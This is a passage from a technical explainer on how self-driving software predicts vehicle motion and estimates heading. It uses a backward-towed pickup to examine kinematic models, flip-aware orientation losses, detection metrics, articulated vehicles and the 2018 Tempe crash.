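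If the predictor moves the pickup to the middle of the lane and aligns its box with the road, the predicted box is 0.8 metres clear of the next lane. Even if the predictor keeps the box's angle, centring the box reduces the predicted intrusion from 0.75 to 0.11 metres. A forecast with a final error of 0.6 metres would count as excellent by minFDE, but it would miss most or all of the intrusion, which the planner must account for.

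Isele, Gupta and colleagues (2024) write in *Gaussian Lane Keeping* that lane following predicts with too much confidence that vehicles will keep to the middle of the lane, which matters most when a car drives close to the edge. They add that such deviations are small or rare, so they barely affect scores for a whole dataset. Their method combines a constant-velocity forecast with a lane-following one at every time step and gives more weight to whichever has the smaller assumed uncertainty. The constant-velocity forecast has more weight at first, and the lane-following forecast has more later.

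They also suggest dropping the lane assumption when a vehicle's angle to the lane is extreme, for example above 30 degrees. The pickup would not meet this threshold, because its body is at only 20 degrees. Their equations also take a vehicle's heading from its velocity, which for the pickup points exactly along the lane, so the calculated angle would be zero.

### What learned predictors inherit

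A neural network doesn't need to contain any of these rules, but many designers add one at the output. *Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions*, from Uber's self-driving unit, uses the bicycle equations in the output layer and limits acceleration to 8 metres per second squared and steering to 45 degrees. The layer starts with the tracked position, heading and speed and calculates each step from the one before, so a misleading initial heading affects the whole six-second path.

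The layer eliminated turns too tight for the vehicle, which had appeared in 26 per cent of the network's predicted paths without it. It also reduced the average heading error after six seconds from 7.7 to 4.9 degrees, while the position error hardly changed (4.25 metres without the layer, 4.21 with it). But the paper cites support for the bicycle model only for "non-articulated vehicles" in normal driving, and says other types of vehicle need their own equations.

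Uber's team produced its training paths with a tracker whose Kalman filter, like the layer, used the bicycle equations to project each vehicle forward. If the tracker had followed a towed pickup, it could have bent the recorded path towards that of a normal car before the network was trained on it.

Other predictors use the simpler unicycle model, which has no wheelbase. The network in *Trajectron++* outputs an acceleration and a rate of turn, and the predicted position then moves only along the heading. Baden and colleagues adopted the same equations for vehicles and cyclists because they require no measurements of the individual vehicle. Their model limits a vehicle's path to a curvature of 0.3 per metre, so the tightest turn has a radius of about 3.3 metres.

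A network with a layer like this can avoid a sideways error of 10 metres if the layer allows negative speeds. It can turn the pickup's heading by 20 degrees within the first 1.2 metres and then drive it straight along the road, which leaves the path only about 0.2 metres off. A real car could not turn that sharply at that speed, but limits on curvature and on acceleration along the path allow such a turn. The forecast orientation is then wrong, because the box lies parallel to the road and outside the next lane. The network can therefore forecast either the path or the body angle correctly, but not both.

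Whether a network would learn even this partial workaround depends on its training examples, and designers tend to treat motion that breaks the equations as noise, often correctly. Baden and colleagues found that 27 per cent of the recorded paths in the Argoverse 2 validation data broke their limits at some point. One path implied an acceleration of 202 metres per second squared, about 20 times that of gravity. Even with the best choice of controls, their layer reproduced the recorded paths with an average error of 0.21 metres. But a faulty measurement and a real vehicle towed on a hook can both look like a car doing something impossible.

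Designers can also add the assumption after the network has made its forecast. *Markovian Dynamics Enforcer* (2026) uses a bicycle model to correct three-second forecasts from three kinds of network with no built-in vehicle physics. The model has a reference wheelbase of 2.7 metres, and the method learns an adjustment for each vehicle. An adjustable wheelbase helps with long and short cars, but it still doesn't let the rear axle move sideways, so this kind of correction could spoil a correct forecast for the towed pickup.

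### Where constant velocity fails

Replacing all of these methods with constant velocity would remove a rare error but introduce common ones. In scenes that Ettinger and colleagues selected because road users interact in them, constant velocity had a minADE of 10.3 metres for vehicles, compared with 2.4 metres for their best simple learned model. Isele and colleagues say its main weakness is turns, and note that its forecast leaves the lane even on the slight curves of a motorway.

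A constant-velocity forecast quickly goes wrong in a bend. A vehicle that follows a bend of 100 metres radius at 10 metres per second is 4.5 metres to the side of its straight-line forecast after three seconds, which is more than a lane's width. On a motorway curve of 1,000 metres radius at 30 metres per second, the error after three seconds is 4 metres. The forecast for the towed pickup goes wrong in the same way when the truck pulls it round a bend.

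Adding the lane corrects such errors but requires assumptions about how vehicles follow lanes. In one comparison in *Context-Aware Timewise VAEs for Real-Time Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2023), a predictor that kept every vehicle in its lane did worse than constant velocity (an average error of 5.45 metres against 4.61) because it ignored lane changes.

Braking causes an error along the path instead of across it. If the tow truck brakes at 4 metres per second squared from 10 metres per second, it stops after 12.5 metres. A constant-velocity predictor places it 30 metres ahead after three seconds, which overestimates the clear road in front of a following car by 17.5 metres. Assuming that the current acceleration also continues may not fix this, because Isele and colleagues show that accelerations calculated from tracked speeds are noisy and seldom stay constant. In one of the Uber team's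 examples, a constant-acceleration predictor forecast that a car braking for a red light would stop and then reverse.

A constant-velocity model mispredicts a trailer's path in a tight corner, even when the truck's speed is steady. For example, a truck's rear axle might follow a circle of 15 metres radius at 5 metres per second, with the trailer's axle 8 metres behind a hitch directly above the truck's rear axle. When the truck begins to turn, the trailer is still moving straight ahead. The model predicts that the trailer will continue along that line, but the towing equation puts its axle 2.8 metres to the side after three seconds.

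Assuming that the trailer will follow in the truck's tracks is also wrong. In a long steady turn, the formula in Ljungqvist and colleagues gives the trailer axle a radius of

$$\sqrt{15^2 - 8^2} \approx 12.7 \text{ metres},$$

so it runs 2.3 metres inside the truck's path. Ljungqvist and Axehill call this effect off-tracking, and it is the reason why a long lorry can sweep over a cyclist who is waiting well clear of the cab. The towing equation predicts both the corner-cutting trailer and the pickup at its fixed angle. To use it, a predictor must know that the two bodies are joined, forecast the truck's path first, and start from a correct estimate of the angle between them.

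## Estimating which way a vehicle faces

The towing equation starts from the angle of the pickup's body, which a self-driving car's detector estimates as part of the bounding box. The estimate can be a few degrees off, or it can get the axis right but mistake the front for the back, which engineers call a 180-degree flip. Good lidar detectors find a vehicle's axis to within about two degrees, so most of their large errors are flips. A flipped box covers the same patch of road as a correct one, so the error is easy to overlook.

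### What lidar shows of a car

Lidar pulses reach only the sides of a vehicle that face the sensor. Seen from above, the points usually form an L, with one arm along the vehicle's side and the other along its front or rear. In *Low-cost LIDAR based Vehicle Pose Estimation and Tracking*, Fu, Dong and colleagues (2019) labelled 5,353 lidar views of cars around a university campus in Pittsburgh. The points formed an L in 5,037 of them, showed only the rear in 201 and showed only a side in 115. Their method fits straight lines to the points and takes the vehicle's angle from the line with the most points. This gives the vehicle's axis but not which end is the front, because the L looks much the same whether its short arm is a front bumper or a rear one.

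The front and back of a car differ in small details, such as the slope of the windscreen and the height of the bonnet, and a detector needs many points to register them. Suppose a lidar's beams are 0.4 degrees apart vertically. At 50 metres the rows of points are 35 centimetres apart, so four or five rows land on a car 1.5 metres tall, and the difference in height between its bonnet and its boot can fall between two of them. A pickup's direction is easier to detect because its cab stands well forward of an open bed, but only if enough points land on both. *nuScenes* (2019), which introduced a widely used dataset of driving in Boston and Singapore, reports up to 12,000 lidar points on an object 3 metres away and up to 100 on one 80 metres away.

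### Why many detectors ignore the difference

A network learns by adjusting itself to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Designers rarely train on the angle itself, because 359 degrees and 1 degree are far apart as numbers but almost the same direction. A common solution is to have the network output a sine and a cosine. If $\theta$ is the true heading and $\hat\theta$ the estimate, the full-range loss is

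$$L_{\text{full}} = \ell(\sin\hat\theta - \sin\theta) + \ell(\cos\hat\theta - \cos\theta).$$

Here $\ell$ is the smooth L1 error. In its usual form, it is half the square of the difference when the absolute difference is less than 1, and the absolute difference minus a half otherwise.

This loss works badly when the points show a car's axis clearly but either end is equally likely to be the front. If we measure angles from that axis, the correct cosine is either 1 or −1. If the network outputs 1, the loss is zero half the time and 1.5 the other half, which averages 0.75. If it outputs 0, the loss is 0.5 every time. The lowest average loss therefore comes from a sine and a cosine that are both zero. These define no direction, so small disturbances determine the predicted angle, which may not even lie along the car's axis.

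The half-range loss avoids this by doubling the angles:

$$L_{\text{half}} = \ell(\sin 2\hat\theta - \sin 2\theta) + \ell(\cos 2\hat\theta - \cos 2\theta).$$

Turning a vehicle by 180 degrees adds 360 degrees to $2\theta$, so the sine and cosine stay the same and the training loss doesn't penalize a prediction that points backwards. Training can then focus on the vehicle's axis, but the network no longer learns which end is the front.

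Lang, Vora and colleagues (2018), in *PointPillars*, reached a similar result with a loss on the sine of the difference between the two angles, which is also zero when the box is flipped. Because this loss, they write, "cannot distinguish flipped boxes", they added a separate classifier to choose the direction. In training, the classifier's loss has a weight of 0.2 and the box loss has a weight of 2. Cui, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Vehicle Orientation Estimation for Joint Detection-Prediction Models*, list PointPillars among the half-range methods, but this describes only its box loss, since the classifier lets the full detector tell front from back.

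### The flip-aware loss

Cui and colleagues, who worked at Uber's self-driving unit, wanted the accuracy of the half-range loss without losing the front. Their network outputs the sine and cosine of the full heading, plus a probability $\hat p$ that this heading is flipped. Training calculates the full-range loss twice, once for the estimate as it stands and once after turning it by 180 degrees, which gives $L_{\text{flipped}}$. The smaller of the two counts:

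$$L = L_{\text{half}} + \min(L_{\text{full}}, L_{\text{flipped}}) + \text{CE}(\hat p, f).$$

The label $f$ is 1 if the turned estimate fits better and 0 if it does not. CE is the cross-entropy, which here is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. (The original formula adds up the heading losses over every future moment that the network forecasts.)

The table shows how the losses treat different errors for a vehicle whose true heading is zero degrees. The last column leaves out the cross-entropy.

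| Error in the estimate | Half-range | Full-range | Half-range plus full-range | Flip-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20° | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 90° | 1.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 160° | 0.23 | 1.50 | 1.73 | 0.29 |
| 180° | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 |

The flip-aware loss is no higher for an estimate that is 160 degrees out than for one that is 20 degrees out, so training pushes the estimate towards the nearer end of the axis. The cross-entropy term trains the network to predict whether the estimate is flipped. For a flipped estimate, it adds 0.11 to the loss if the network gave a flip probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gave 0.1. A network that cannot distinguish front from back can output 0.5, which adds 0.69, and still get the axis right. After training, the software rotates every heading whose flip probability $\hat p$ exceeds 0.5 by 180 degrees and replaces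 $\hat p$ with $1-\hat p$.

### The 2020 test on nuScenes

Cui's team added each loss in turn to the same network, MultiXNet, which jointly detects vehicles and forecasts their paths from a map and half a second of lidar data. They trained each version three times. Average precision, the standard detection score, is higher when a detector finds more vehicles with enough overlap between the estimated and true boxes, and lower when it raises more false alarms. The axis error is the heading error with front-to-back flips ignored.

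| Loss | Average precision | Axis error | Heading error, all vehicles | Heading error, moving vehicles | Position error after 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-range, doubled angles | 60.8 | 1.72° | 59.9° | 4.7° | 0.99 m |
| Half-range, sine of the difference | 59.5 | 2.06° | 60.2° | 5.0° | 0.97 m |
| Full-range | 57.1 | 2.32° | 8.2° | 2.4° | 1.01 m |
| Four ranges of angle, with a probability for each | 58.0 | 2.14° | 9.8° | 2.6° | 1.01 m |
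| Flip-aware | 60.7 | 1.71° | 9.6° | 2.2° | 0.99 m |

The half-range methods do not distinguish a vehicle's front from its rear, so the team used the direction of the forecast path as the heading. This worked tolerably for moving vehicles and failed for parked ones. If nearly all the large errors were flips, where front and rear are swapped, an average error of 59.9 degrees means about one vehicle in three was flipped. The same calculation gives about one in 22 for the flip-aware loss.

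The flip-aware loss matched the detection score of the best half-range method and removed most of the flips. The plain full-range loss had the lowest heading error, but its average precision was 3.6 points lower. Cui and colleagues suggest that flipped boxes incur such high losses under the full-range method that the network has too little capacity left for accurate detection.

Better headings barely changed the forecasts. The position error after three seconds was 0.99 metres with either the doubled-angle or the flip-aware loss. For moving vehicles alone, it was 2.80 and 2.75 metres respectively, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. MultiXNet forecasts from lidar data and a map without depending on a finished heading, and in ordinary traffic a vehicle's recent movement already mostly shows where it is going. The argument for correct headings therefore depends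 on vehicles that are about to move off and on unusual ones, which hardly affect the average error.

The nuScenes lidar was also sparse. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) reports 34,000 points per frame in nuScenes and 177,000 in Waymo's own dataset. A robotaxi with denser lidar should be able to tell a vehicle's front from its back at a greater distance.

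### When motion points to the wrong end

The flip probability was a useful warning of heading errors, which were small for vehicles with a low probability. Moving vehicles received the lowest probabilities, as Cui and colleagues expected, because a vehicle's motion is strong evidence of its heading. Their network receives ten lidar sweeps from the past half second. A parked car's points stay in the same place in all ten, whereas a car moving at 10 metres per second leaves a trail nearly 5 metres long. Almost every vehicle that leaves such a trail has its front at the leading end, so the network can identify the front without using the vehicle's shape.

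A pickup towed backwards leaves the same trail as one driven forwards, but its tail is in front. The map may also mislead the network, since vehicles usually face their lane's direction of travel. Only the pickup's shape indicates its true heading, and the training data did little to make the network rely on shape for moving vehicles. The network would probably output a flipped heading with a low flip probability, which would give no warning of the error. This is an inference, because Cui and colleagues report no results for towed vehicles. They cite reversing vehicles as one reason for their work but separate their results only into moving and non-moving vehicles.

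A flip also hides the pickup's unusual orientation. Its true heading is 160 degrees from its direction of travel, so any software that checks this angle would detect something odd. After a flip the difference is only 20 degrees, and the pickup looks like a car driving forwards and steering across the tow truck's lane. Given the true heading, a predictor that always moves vehicles front first would raise a false alarm by forecasting that the pickup will come back towards the following car. After a flip, it would forecast that the neighbouring lane is clearing, which is more dangerous.

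Fu and colleagues' tracker stores velocity along two axes separately from the vehicle's angle, so it can record a vehicle that faces one way and moves another. They point out that the two directions can differ when a vehicle turns or changes lane. A tracker that corrects headings towards the direction of travel would fix many 180-degree heading errors in normal traffic, but it would introduce one for every vehicle towed backwards.

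### Detection scores that miss a flip

To calculate average precision, a program first decides which detections match real vehicles. The usual test is intersection over union (IoU), the area the estimated and true boxes share divided by the area they cover together. For cars, the KITTI benchmark, an early and influential test for driving software, requires an IoU of 0.7. The pickup in the worked example is 5.7 metres long and 2 metres wide. If the detector's only error is 20 degrees in the heading, the IoU is 0.62 and the pickup counts as missed, but if the error is 180 degrees, the IoU is 1 and the detection counts as perfect.

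The nuScenes benchmark matches boxes by the distance between their centres instead, at thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. Its designers did this deliberately, to separate finding an object from estimating its size and orientation. They measure heading error on its own, over the full circle, and include it in a combined score, the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS):

$$\text{NDS} = \tfrac{1}{10}\Big[5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(1 - \min(1, E_k)\big)\Big].$$

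Here mAP is average precision, averaged over object types and distance thresholds, and the five errors $E_k$ are in position, size, heading, velocity and attributes such as whether a person is sitting or standing. Heading is worth a tenth of the score, and the formula counts any average heading error above one radian (57 degrees) as one radian. A detector that reversed every heading would therefore lose 0.1 out of 1, the same as one whose headings were off by 60 degrees on average. A detector that reversed one heading in twenty and got the rest right would lose 0.016.

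Readers could identify such a detector from its separate heading error, but researchers often publish only the totals. Zhao, Zheng and Li (2026), in *SARFusion*, compare their detector with earlier ones only by mAP and NDS. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) uses the same two scores to show the benefit of adding camera evidence to a lidar detector.

*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues, 2025), from the self-driving company TIER IV, proposes a latency-aware score that accounts for a detector's delay. It moves each detected object forward by its estimated velocity times the delay, then compares the result with the object's true position after the delay. In the paper's example, a moving vehicle detected with a reversed heading has an average precision of 1.0, but its latency-aware score is 0.25 for a delay of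 100 milliseconds and 0 for 200. With the correct heading, the latency-aware score is 1.0 at 100 milliseconds and 0.75 at 200. An almost stationary vehicle with a reversed heading still scores 1.0 at 200 milliseconds, because it has hardly moved.

The latency-aware score may not catch a flipped tow, however, because its formula includes the estimated velocity but not the heading. A detector that swapped the pickup's front and rear but measured its velocity correctly would still get full marks.

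### Detection scores that include heading

Average orientation similarity (AOS), from the KITTI benchmark, multiplies each correct detection by a weight that depends on the heading error $\Delta$. Average precision weighted by heading (APH), which Sun and colleagues introduced with Waymo's dataset, does the same with a different weight:

$$w_{\text{AOS}} = \frac{1 + \cos\Delta}{2}, \qquad w_{\text{APH}} = 1 - \frac{\Delta}{\pi}.$$

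Both weights are 1 for a perfect heading and 0 for a flip. For a 20-degree error, AOS gives 0.97 and APH 0.89, so APH is stricter about small errors. (Sun and colleagues print the APH weight without the "one minus", as does the survey *3D Object Detection from Images for Autonomous Driving* (2022). Taken literally, that formula would give a perfect heading no credit.)

In the Uber test, methods with similar average precision had different AOS scores, 40.7 for the doubled-angle loss and 57.9 for the flip-aware loss. Dividing each score by the method's average precision gives 0.67 and 0.95, which again suggests that a third of the vehicles were flipped with the doubled-angle loss and about one in twenty with the flip-aware loss.

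Tanaka and colleagues object that heading-weighted scores penalize an angular error equally whatever the size of the object. In their example, an error of 30 degrees reduces the heading-weighted score to 0.83 for both a large vehicle and a bicycle, although it displaces the large vehicle's corners much further. They propose matching boxes by the average distance between corresponding corners, which gives a score of 0 for the large vehicle and 0.75 for the bicycle. This score penalizes a flip if the program pairs the front left corner of one box with the front left corner of the other, because a flip of the pickup then puts every corner 6 metres out. If the program instead pairs each corner with the nearest one, the error is zero.

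One experiment tested how wrong angles affect a planner by rotating the true boxes from nuPlan, a dataset and simulator for testing planners. The planner's score fell from 0.928 without errors to 0.854 with an error of 7.5 degrees, 0.798 with 15, 0.718 with 30 and 0.654 with 45, while average precision stayed at 100 per cent. A detection delay of half a second reduced the score only to 0.898. The results show that a planner can be sensitive to angle errors that average precision does not measure, but the experiment did not include 180-degree flips.

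However, scores that emphasise heading may not be the best predictors of how well a car drives. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, put 16 trained versions of eight lidar detectors into a complete driving system in the CARLA simulator and compared their detection scores with how well the system drove. The correlation with driving performance was 0.85 for NDS, 0.81 for average precision and 0.74 for AOS. The researchers advise against relying on scores with a strong focus on heading. With 16 data points and a single planner, differences of this size may be due to chance, but they are still a reason not to choose a detector by AOS alone. How much heading matters also depends on the measure used. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) scores detectors by how far their errors change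 a planner's expected path, which penalises heading errors more heavily than NDS does.

### Choosing a loss, a score and subsets

A direction classifier like the one in *PointPillars* is a small addition to a detector that already uses a half-range loss. The flip-aware loss needs one extra output per vehicle and supplies a probability that a predictor can use. When Cui and colleagues removed the half-range term from this loss, average precision fell from 60.7 to 59.6. When they removed the flip probability instead, it fell to 58.9, but the heading error improved from 9.6 to 7.8 degrees. A team that cares only about the average heading error might therefore prefer to add the half-range and full-range losses together.

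None of these losses prevents a network from inferring heading from motion. A detector can instead estimate heading from the latest sweep alone and use earlier sweeps only for position and velocity, where they help. In the *nuScenes* experiments, going from one sweep to ten raised the mAP of a PointPillars detector from 21.9 to 28.8 and cut its velocity error from 1.21 to 0.30 metres per second. An engineer can check how far a detector depends on motion by feeding it ordinary recordings in reverse order, so that every car travels tail first. If the estimated headings flip, the detector was inferring them from motion. This check takes little effort, but it covers only straight backward travel, not a body at an angle to its direction of travel.

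It is best to score average precision, axis error and the share of flips separately. The share of flips is easier to interpret than an average angle, because an average of 10 degrees could come from many small errors or from a few flipped headings. Rare cases can still go unnoticed in an overall share. If one moving vehicle in a thousand travels tail first and the detector flips all of these, the average heading error for moving vehicles rises by less than 0.2 degrees.

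Evaluations therefore need to report results separately for stationary, forward-driving, reversing and towed vehicles. Cui and colleagues count a vehicle as moving if its speed is above 0.5 metres per second. With the same threshold, a program can identify vehicles travelling tail-first by checking whether the labelled heading is more than 90 degrees from the direction of travel, but someone has to mark which of those vehicles are being towed. The heading labels must also come from the vehicle's appearance. If a labelling tool fills them in from the direction of travel, a detector will be marked correct on a vehicle towed backwards only when it mistakes the rear for the front.

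### What cameras add

Cameras record headlights, tail lights, windscreens and number plates, which identify the front of a vehicle even where lidar returns only a few points. Combining the two sensors is now common, and recent designs vary how they do so from object to object. *SARFusion*'s detector has three branches, one using the camera, one using lidar and one using both, and it sends each candidate object to the branch that seems most reliable for it. For example, a distant pedestrian with few lidar points may still be recognisable in the image, while lidar may locate a nearby vehicle more accurately.

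Carelessly combining lidar with camera images can make heading estimates worse. Liu, Wang and Shen (2026) combined lidar with wide-angle fisheye cameras in *Geometry-Aware Fisheye-LiDAR Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection in Low-Overlap Setups*. On a real dataset whose camera positions were known only approximately, the average heading error was 23 degrees for a lidar-only detector, 59 for BEVFusion (a standard fusion method), and 20 for their own method, which learns to give less weight to distorted parts of the image. On simulated data, BEVFusion had a larger heading error than the lidar-only detector (18 degrees against 12), even though its mAP, a measure of detection accuracy, was slightly higher (0.967 against 0.960).

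Liu and colleagues conclude that camera features are essential for estimating orientation, but their third dataset supports this only weakly. On that dataset, fusion reduced the heading error from 46 to 45 degrees with one type of output layer and increased it from 44 to 45 with another. Fusion is also slower. Tanaka and colleagues measured 119 milliseconds per frame for BEVFusion and 80 for a comparable lidar-only detector. BEVFusion scored higher when latency was ignored, but lower on the latency-aware score. With optimised software, the times fell to 20 milliseconds for BEVFusion and 9 for the lidar-only detector, and BEVFusion scored higher even with latency counted.

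A camera in the car behind the towed pickup would have a good view of its grille and headlights, which face away from the camera on an ordinary vehicle travelling in the same direction. A network that fuses this image with past sweeps receives conflicting evidence, because the trail of points from those sweeps suggests the opposite heading. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report how often their detectors get the heading of a backward-moving vehicle wrong by 180 degrees.

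## Representing joined vehicles and objects that fit no category

Even if the software gets the pickup's angle right, it must still choose whether to treat the tow truck and the pickup as one object or two. The same choice arises for a bendy bus and for a person pushing a bicycle. The choice determines which objects the tracker keeps a history of and which movements the predictor can represent.

### One box or two

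The simplest choice is a single box around the truck and its load. This works well for a lorry and trailer on a straight road, because the pair moves as one body and the forecast cannot separate them. It works badly when the two are out of line. Suppose the tow truck in the worked example is 2.4 metres wide and 7 metres long from front bumper to hitch. The smallest box parallel to the road that contains both vehicles is 11.8 metres long and 3.8 metres wide. It correctly extends 0.75 metres into the next lane, but it does so along its whole length, whereas the pickup blocks only 2.3 metres of that lane's length. If the detector instead gives the box the usual width of a truck, the box leaves out the corner of the pickup that sticks into the next lane.

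A single box fits an articulated vehicle worse in a bend. An 18-metre bendy bus with two equal sections at 40 degrees to each other needs a box of about 17.8 by 5.5 metres, and the bus fills less than half of it. The box also has only one velocity, although the two sections move in different directions. The poor fit shows up in recorded data as a box that grows when the vehicle enters a bend and shrinks when it leaves.

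Two independent boxes follow the shape and angle of each body, and ordinary detectors can already produce them, but forecasting the boxes separately can produce motions that the hitch would prevent. If a predictor produces six paths for the truck and six for the pickup, there are 36 combinations, and in most of them the pickup goes somewhere the truck could not pull it. Small speed errors can also separate the boxes. If the forecast makes a truck 1 metre per second too fast and its trailer 1 metre per second too slow, the predicted gap between them grows by 6 metres in three seconds, and the planner may treat the space containing the tow bar as free for a car to enter. Engineers can check for this failure by measuring the distance between the predicted boxes at the hitch, which should not change.

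A detector may also switch between the two descriptions, for instance when the load hides the truck from a car directly behind. Each switch can end one track and start another with no history.

### Adding the hitch

A third representation keeps both boxes and adds the joint. Let $\mathbf p_1$ and $\mathbf p_2$ be the centres of the truck and the load, and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ the angles of their axes, with $\theta_2$ pointing from the load's trailing end towards the hitch. If $\mathbf u(\theta)$ is a step of one metre in direction $\theta$, and the hitch lies $a$ metres behind the truck's centre and $b$ metres ahead of the load's centre, then

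$$\mathbf p_1 - a\,\mathbf u(\theta_1) = \mathbf p_2 + b\,\mathbf u(\theta_2).$$

Two free boxes each have two coordinates and an angle, which makes six unknowns. The constraint removes two of them, leaving the truck's position and angle and the load's angle. The towing equation then turns a forecast of the truck's path into a forecast of the load's motion.

The software can mistake two cars in a slow queue for one car towing another, because they keep a short, steady gap. It will then forecast that the second car follows the first round a corner. The error becomes apparent when one car brakes or turns and the gap grows more than a hitch would allow.

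Even when a system links two bodies correctly, a mistake about one can also spread to the other, as in the Cruise bus collision. But the same link could have let the car infer from the rear section's visible braking that the hidden front section was braking too.

A network needs labelled examples to learn to recognise links between vehicles. In *CATS-V2V* (2025), a dataset of recordings from cars that share sensor data, annotators draw a separate box for each vehicle and can add a "virtual link" between two of them, such as a pickup and the trailer it is towing. The boxes give the angle between the two bodies, and the link marks them as a pair.

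Articulated vehicles are scarce in older datasets. The summary sheet *data card nuScenes* lists 493,322 boxes for cars, 14,501 for rigid buses and 1,820 for bendy buses. *nuScenes* merges the two kinds of bus into one class for its detection and tracking tasks. Bendy buses make up about one in nine boxes in that class, so a detector could handle them poorly and still score well on buses overall.

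### Research on a truck's own trailer

Most recent research on perceiving articulated vehicles concerns a truck's own trailer. In *Mind the Hitch*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) aim to combine cameras on a truck's cab with cameras on its trailer. The joint, the suspension and the load constantly shift the two sets of cameras relative to each other, so a calibration can become inaccurate within milliseconds. They criticise MAN TruckScenes, which they call the first public benchmark for trucks, because it models truck and trailer as one rigid body. Their network estimates the trailer's position and orientation from six cameras, three on the cab and three at the trailer's rear. In simulation, the version with the smallest position error was off by 0.45 metres on average.

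Zhang and colleagues use a Kalman filter to combine camera images with a towing equation. They tested this method on a real truck with four trailers.

A self-driving car has no cameras on another truck's trailer and no access to the truck's steering or speed sensors, but it can see both the truck and the trailer from outside. If lidar measures the direction of the long axis of each to within about two degrees, the angle between them is accurate to about three degrees, which is enough to tell a lasting 20-degree angle from a straight tow.

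Some assumptions that suit a truck's own trailer would be wrong for the Phoenix pickup. Zhang and colleagues note that methods based only on motion signals often need a starting angle, which they may set to zero while the truck drives straight. For the pickup in the worked example, that would be wrong by 20 degrees. Zhang and colleagues take the starting angle from the camera instead. However, when an image differs greatly from the training images, as one of a pickup hanging backwards from a hook does, their filter gives the camera less weight and relies mainly on the equation, in which any angle shrinks towards zero on a straight road. The filter would therefore discount a correct measurement and wrongly estimate that the pickup was straightening out. It was not designed for this use, but anyone adapting it to other people's vehicles would have to change the fallback.

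### The Tempe crash

A hitch model helps only if the software recognises the two bodies as vehicles. A predictor can fail when its forecasts depend too heavily on categories, as a crash in 2018 showed. On the evening of 18 March that year, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct what the software did.

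| Time before impact | Category | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Moves along the lane to the left of the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Moves along the left lane |
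| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Moves along the car's own lane |

The software detected the woman in good time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever it changed her category, the predictor stopped using her earlier positions and, without a history, usually forecast that she would stay where she was. Once she had kept a category long enough to build up a short history, the predictor gave her the usual goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, which was to travel along it. The software gave objects in the category "other" no goal, treated them as stationary, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

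The NTSB's measurements give a rough idea of how useful the discarded history would have been. The woman was about 3 metres from the median when the car first detected her. At 3.9 seconds before impact, she had just entered the left through lane, about 6 metres from the median, so she was walking at roughly 1.8 metres per second. At that speed, she would be about 13 metres from the median at the moment of impact, inside the car's lane. At the 3.9-second mark, the car was still 74 metres away, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres within the software's braking limits. A constant-velocity forecast would therefore have predicted the collision early enough for the car to stop, even if the software could not classify her.

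The lost history was one of several causes. When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do. It was also not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe. The safety operator was looking at a phone streaming a television show. The NTSB criticises Uber's management of these risks as well as the operator's inattention.

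Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its category changes. In the company's simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. That version could also predict that pedestrians would cross outside a crosswalk, so the simulation does not isolate the benefit of keeping the history. Still, the change is easy to make, and it would help with joined vehicles that the detector labels as a truck at one moment and as a car and a trailer at the next.

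### A grid of moving cells

Occupancy flow represents traffic without dividing it into separate objects. The software divides a top-down view of the road into small cells and estimates the probability that each cell is occupied and the velocity of whatever occupies it. *MotionNet* (Wu, 2020) uses a closely related grid, in which a network estimates a category and a motion for every cell from a sequence of lidar sweeps. The paper's example of something an object detector might miss is a person in a wheelchair. The *nuScenes* detection task excludes wheelchairs, pushchairs, animals and debris, so a detector isn't penalized there for missing them.

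A grid works well for awkward shapes. A bent bus, for example, fills a bent set of cells, and the software doesn't need to give the towed pickup a heading. With 25-centimetre cells, the part of the pickup in the next lane covers about 14 cells. If the software moves each of those cells forward at 10 metres per second, they will still be in the next lane three seconds later.

The grid's weakness is that nothing links the cells of one vehicle. If the estimated velocities at the two ends of the pickup differ by 1 metre per second, the forecast stretches or squashes it by 3 metres in three seconds. A grid also blends alternative futures. If a truck may turn left or go straight on, the grid assigns some probability to cells along both routes without indicating that they represent the same truck. On an engineer's display, both problems appear as patches that smear and fade as the forecast reaches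 further ahead. The planner needs a rule for how low a patch's probability must be before the car can ignore it. A grid built only from current sensor data may also show the front of a hidden bus section as empty road.

Ignoring categories also makes forecasts less accurate in ordinary traffic. *BE-STI* (Wang, 2022) measured this by giving MotionNet the true categories as an extra input. On nuScenes data, the average error fell from 0.95 to 0.80 metres for objects moving faster than 5 metres per second, and from 0.23 to 0.21 metres for slower ones. This supports using an object's category as evidence about its motion, but not making the forecast depend on the category, as Uber's software did.

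### Learning objects from their motion

Class-agnostic methods can also produce ordinary boxes. In *Motion Inspired Unsupervised Perception and Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2022), Najibi, Ji and colleagues at Waymo built a system that automatically labels anything that moves, then trained a detector and a predictor on those labels. The paper does not describe the software in Waymo's robotaxis.

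The system first estimates scene flow, the movement of each lidar point from one sweep to the next. It removes the ground and other points that are clearly not moving, and splits the rest into connected groups. For each group, a small neural network looks for movements $\mathbf f_i$ that carry the points $\mathbf p_i$ onto the next sweep. In simplified form, it minimises

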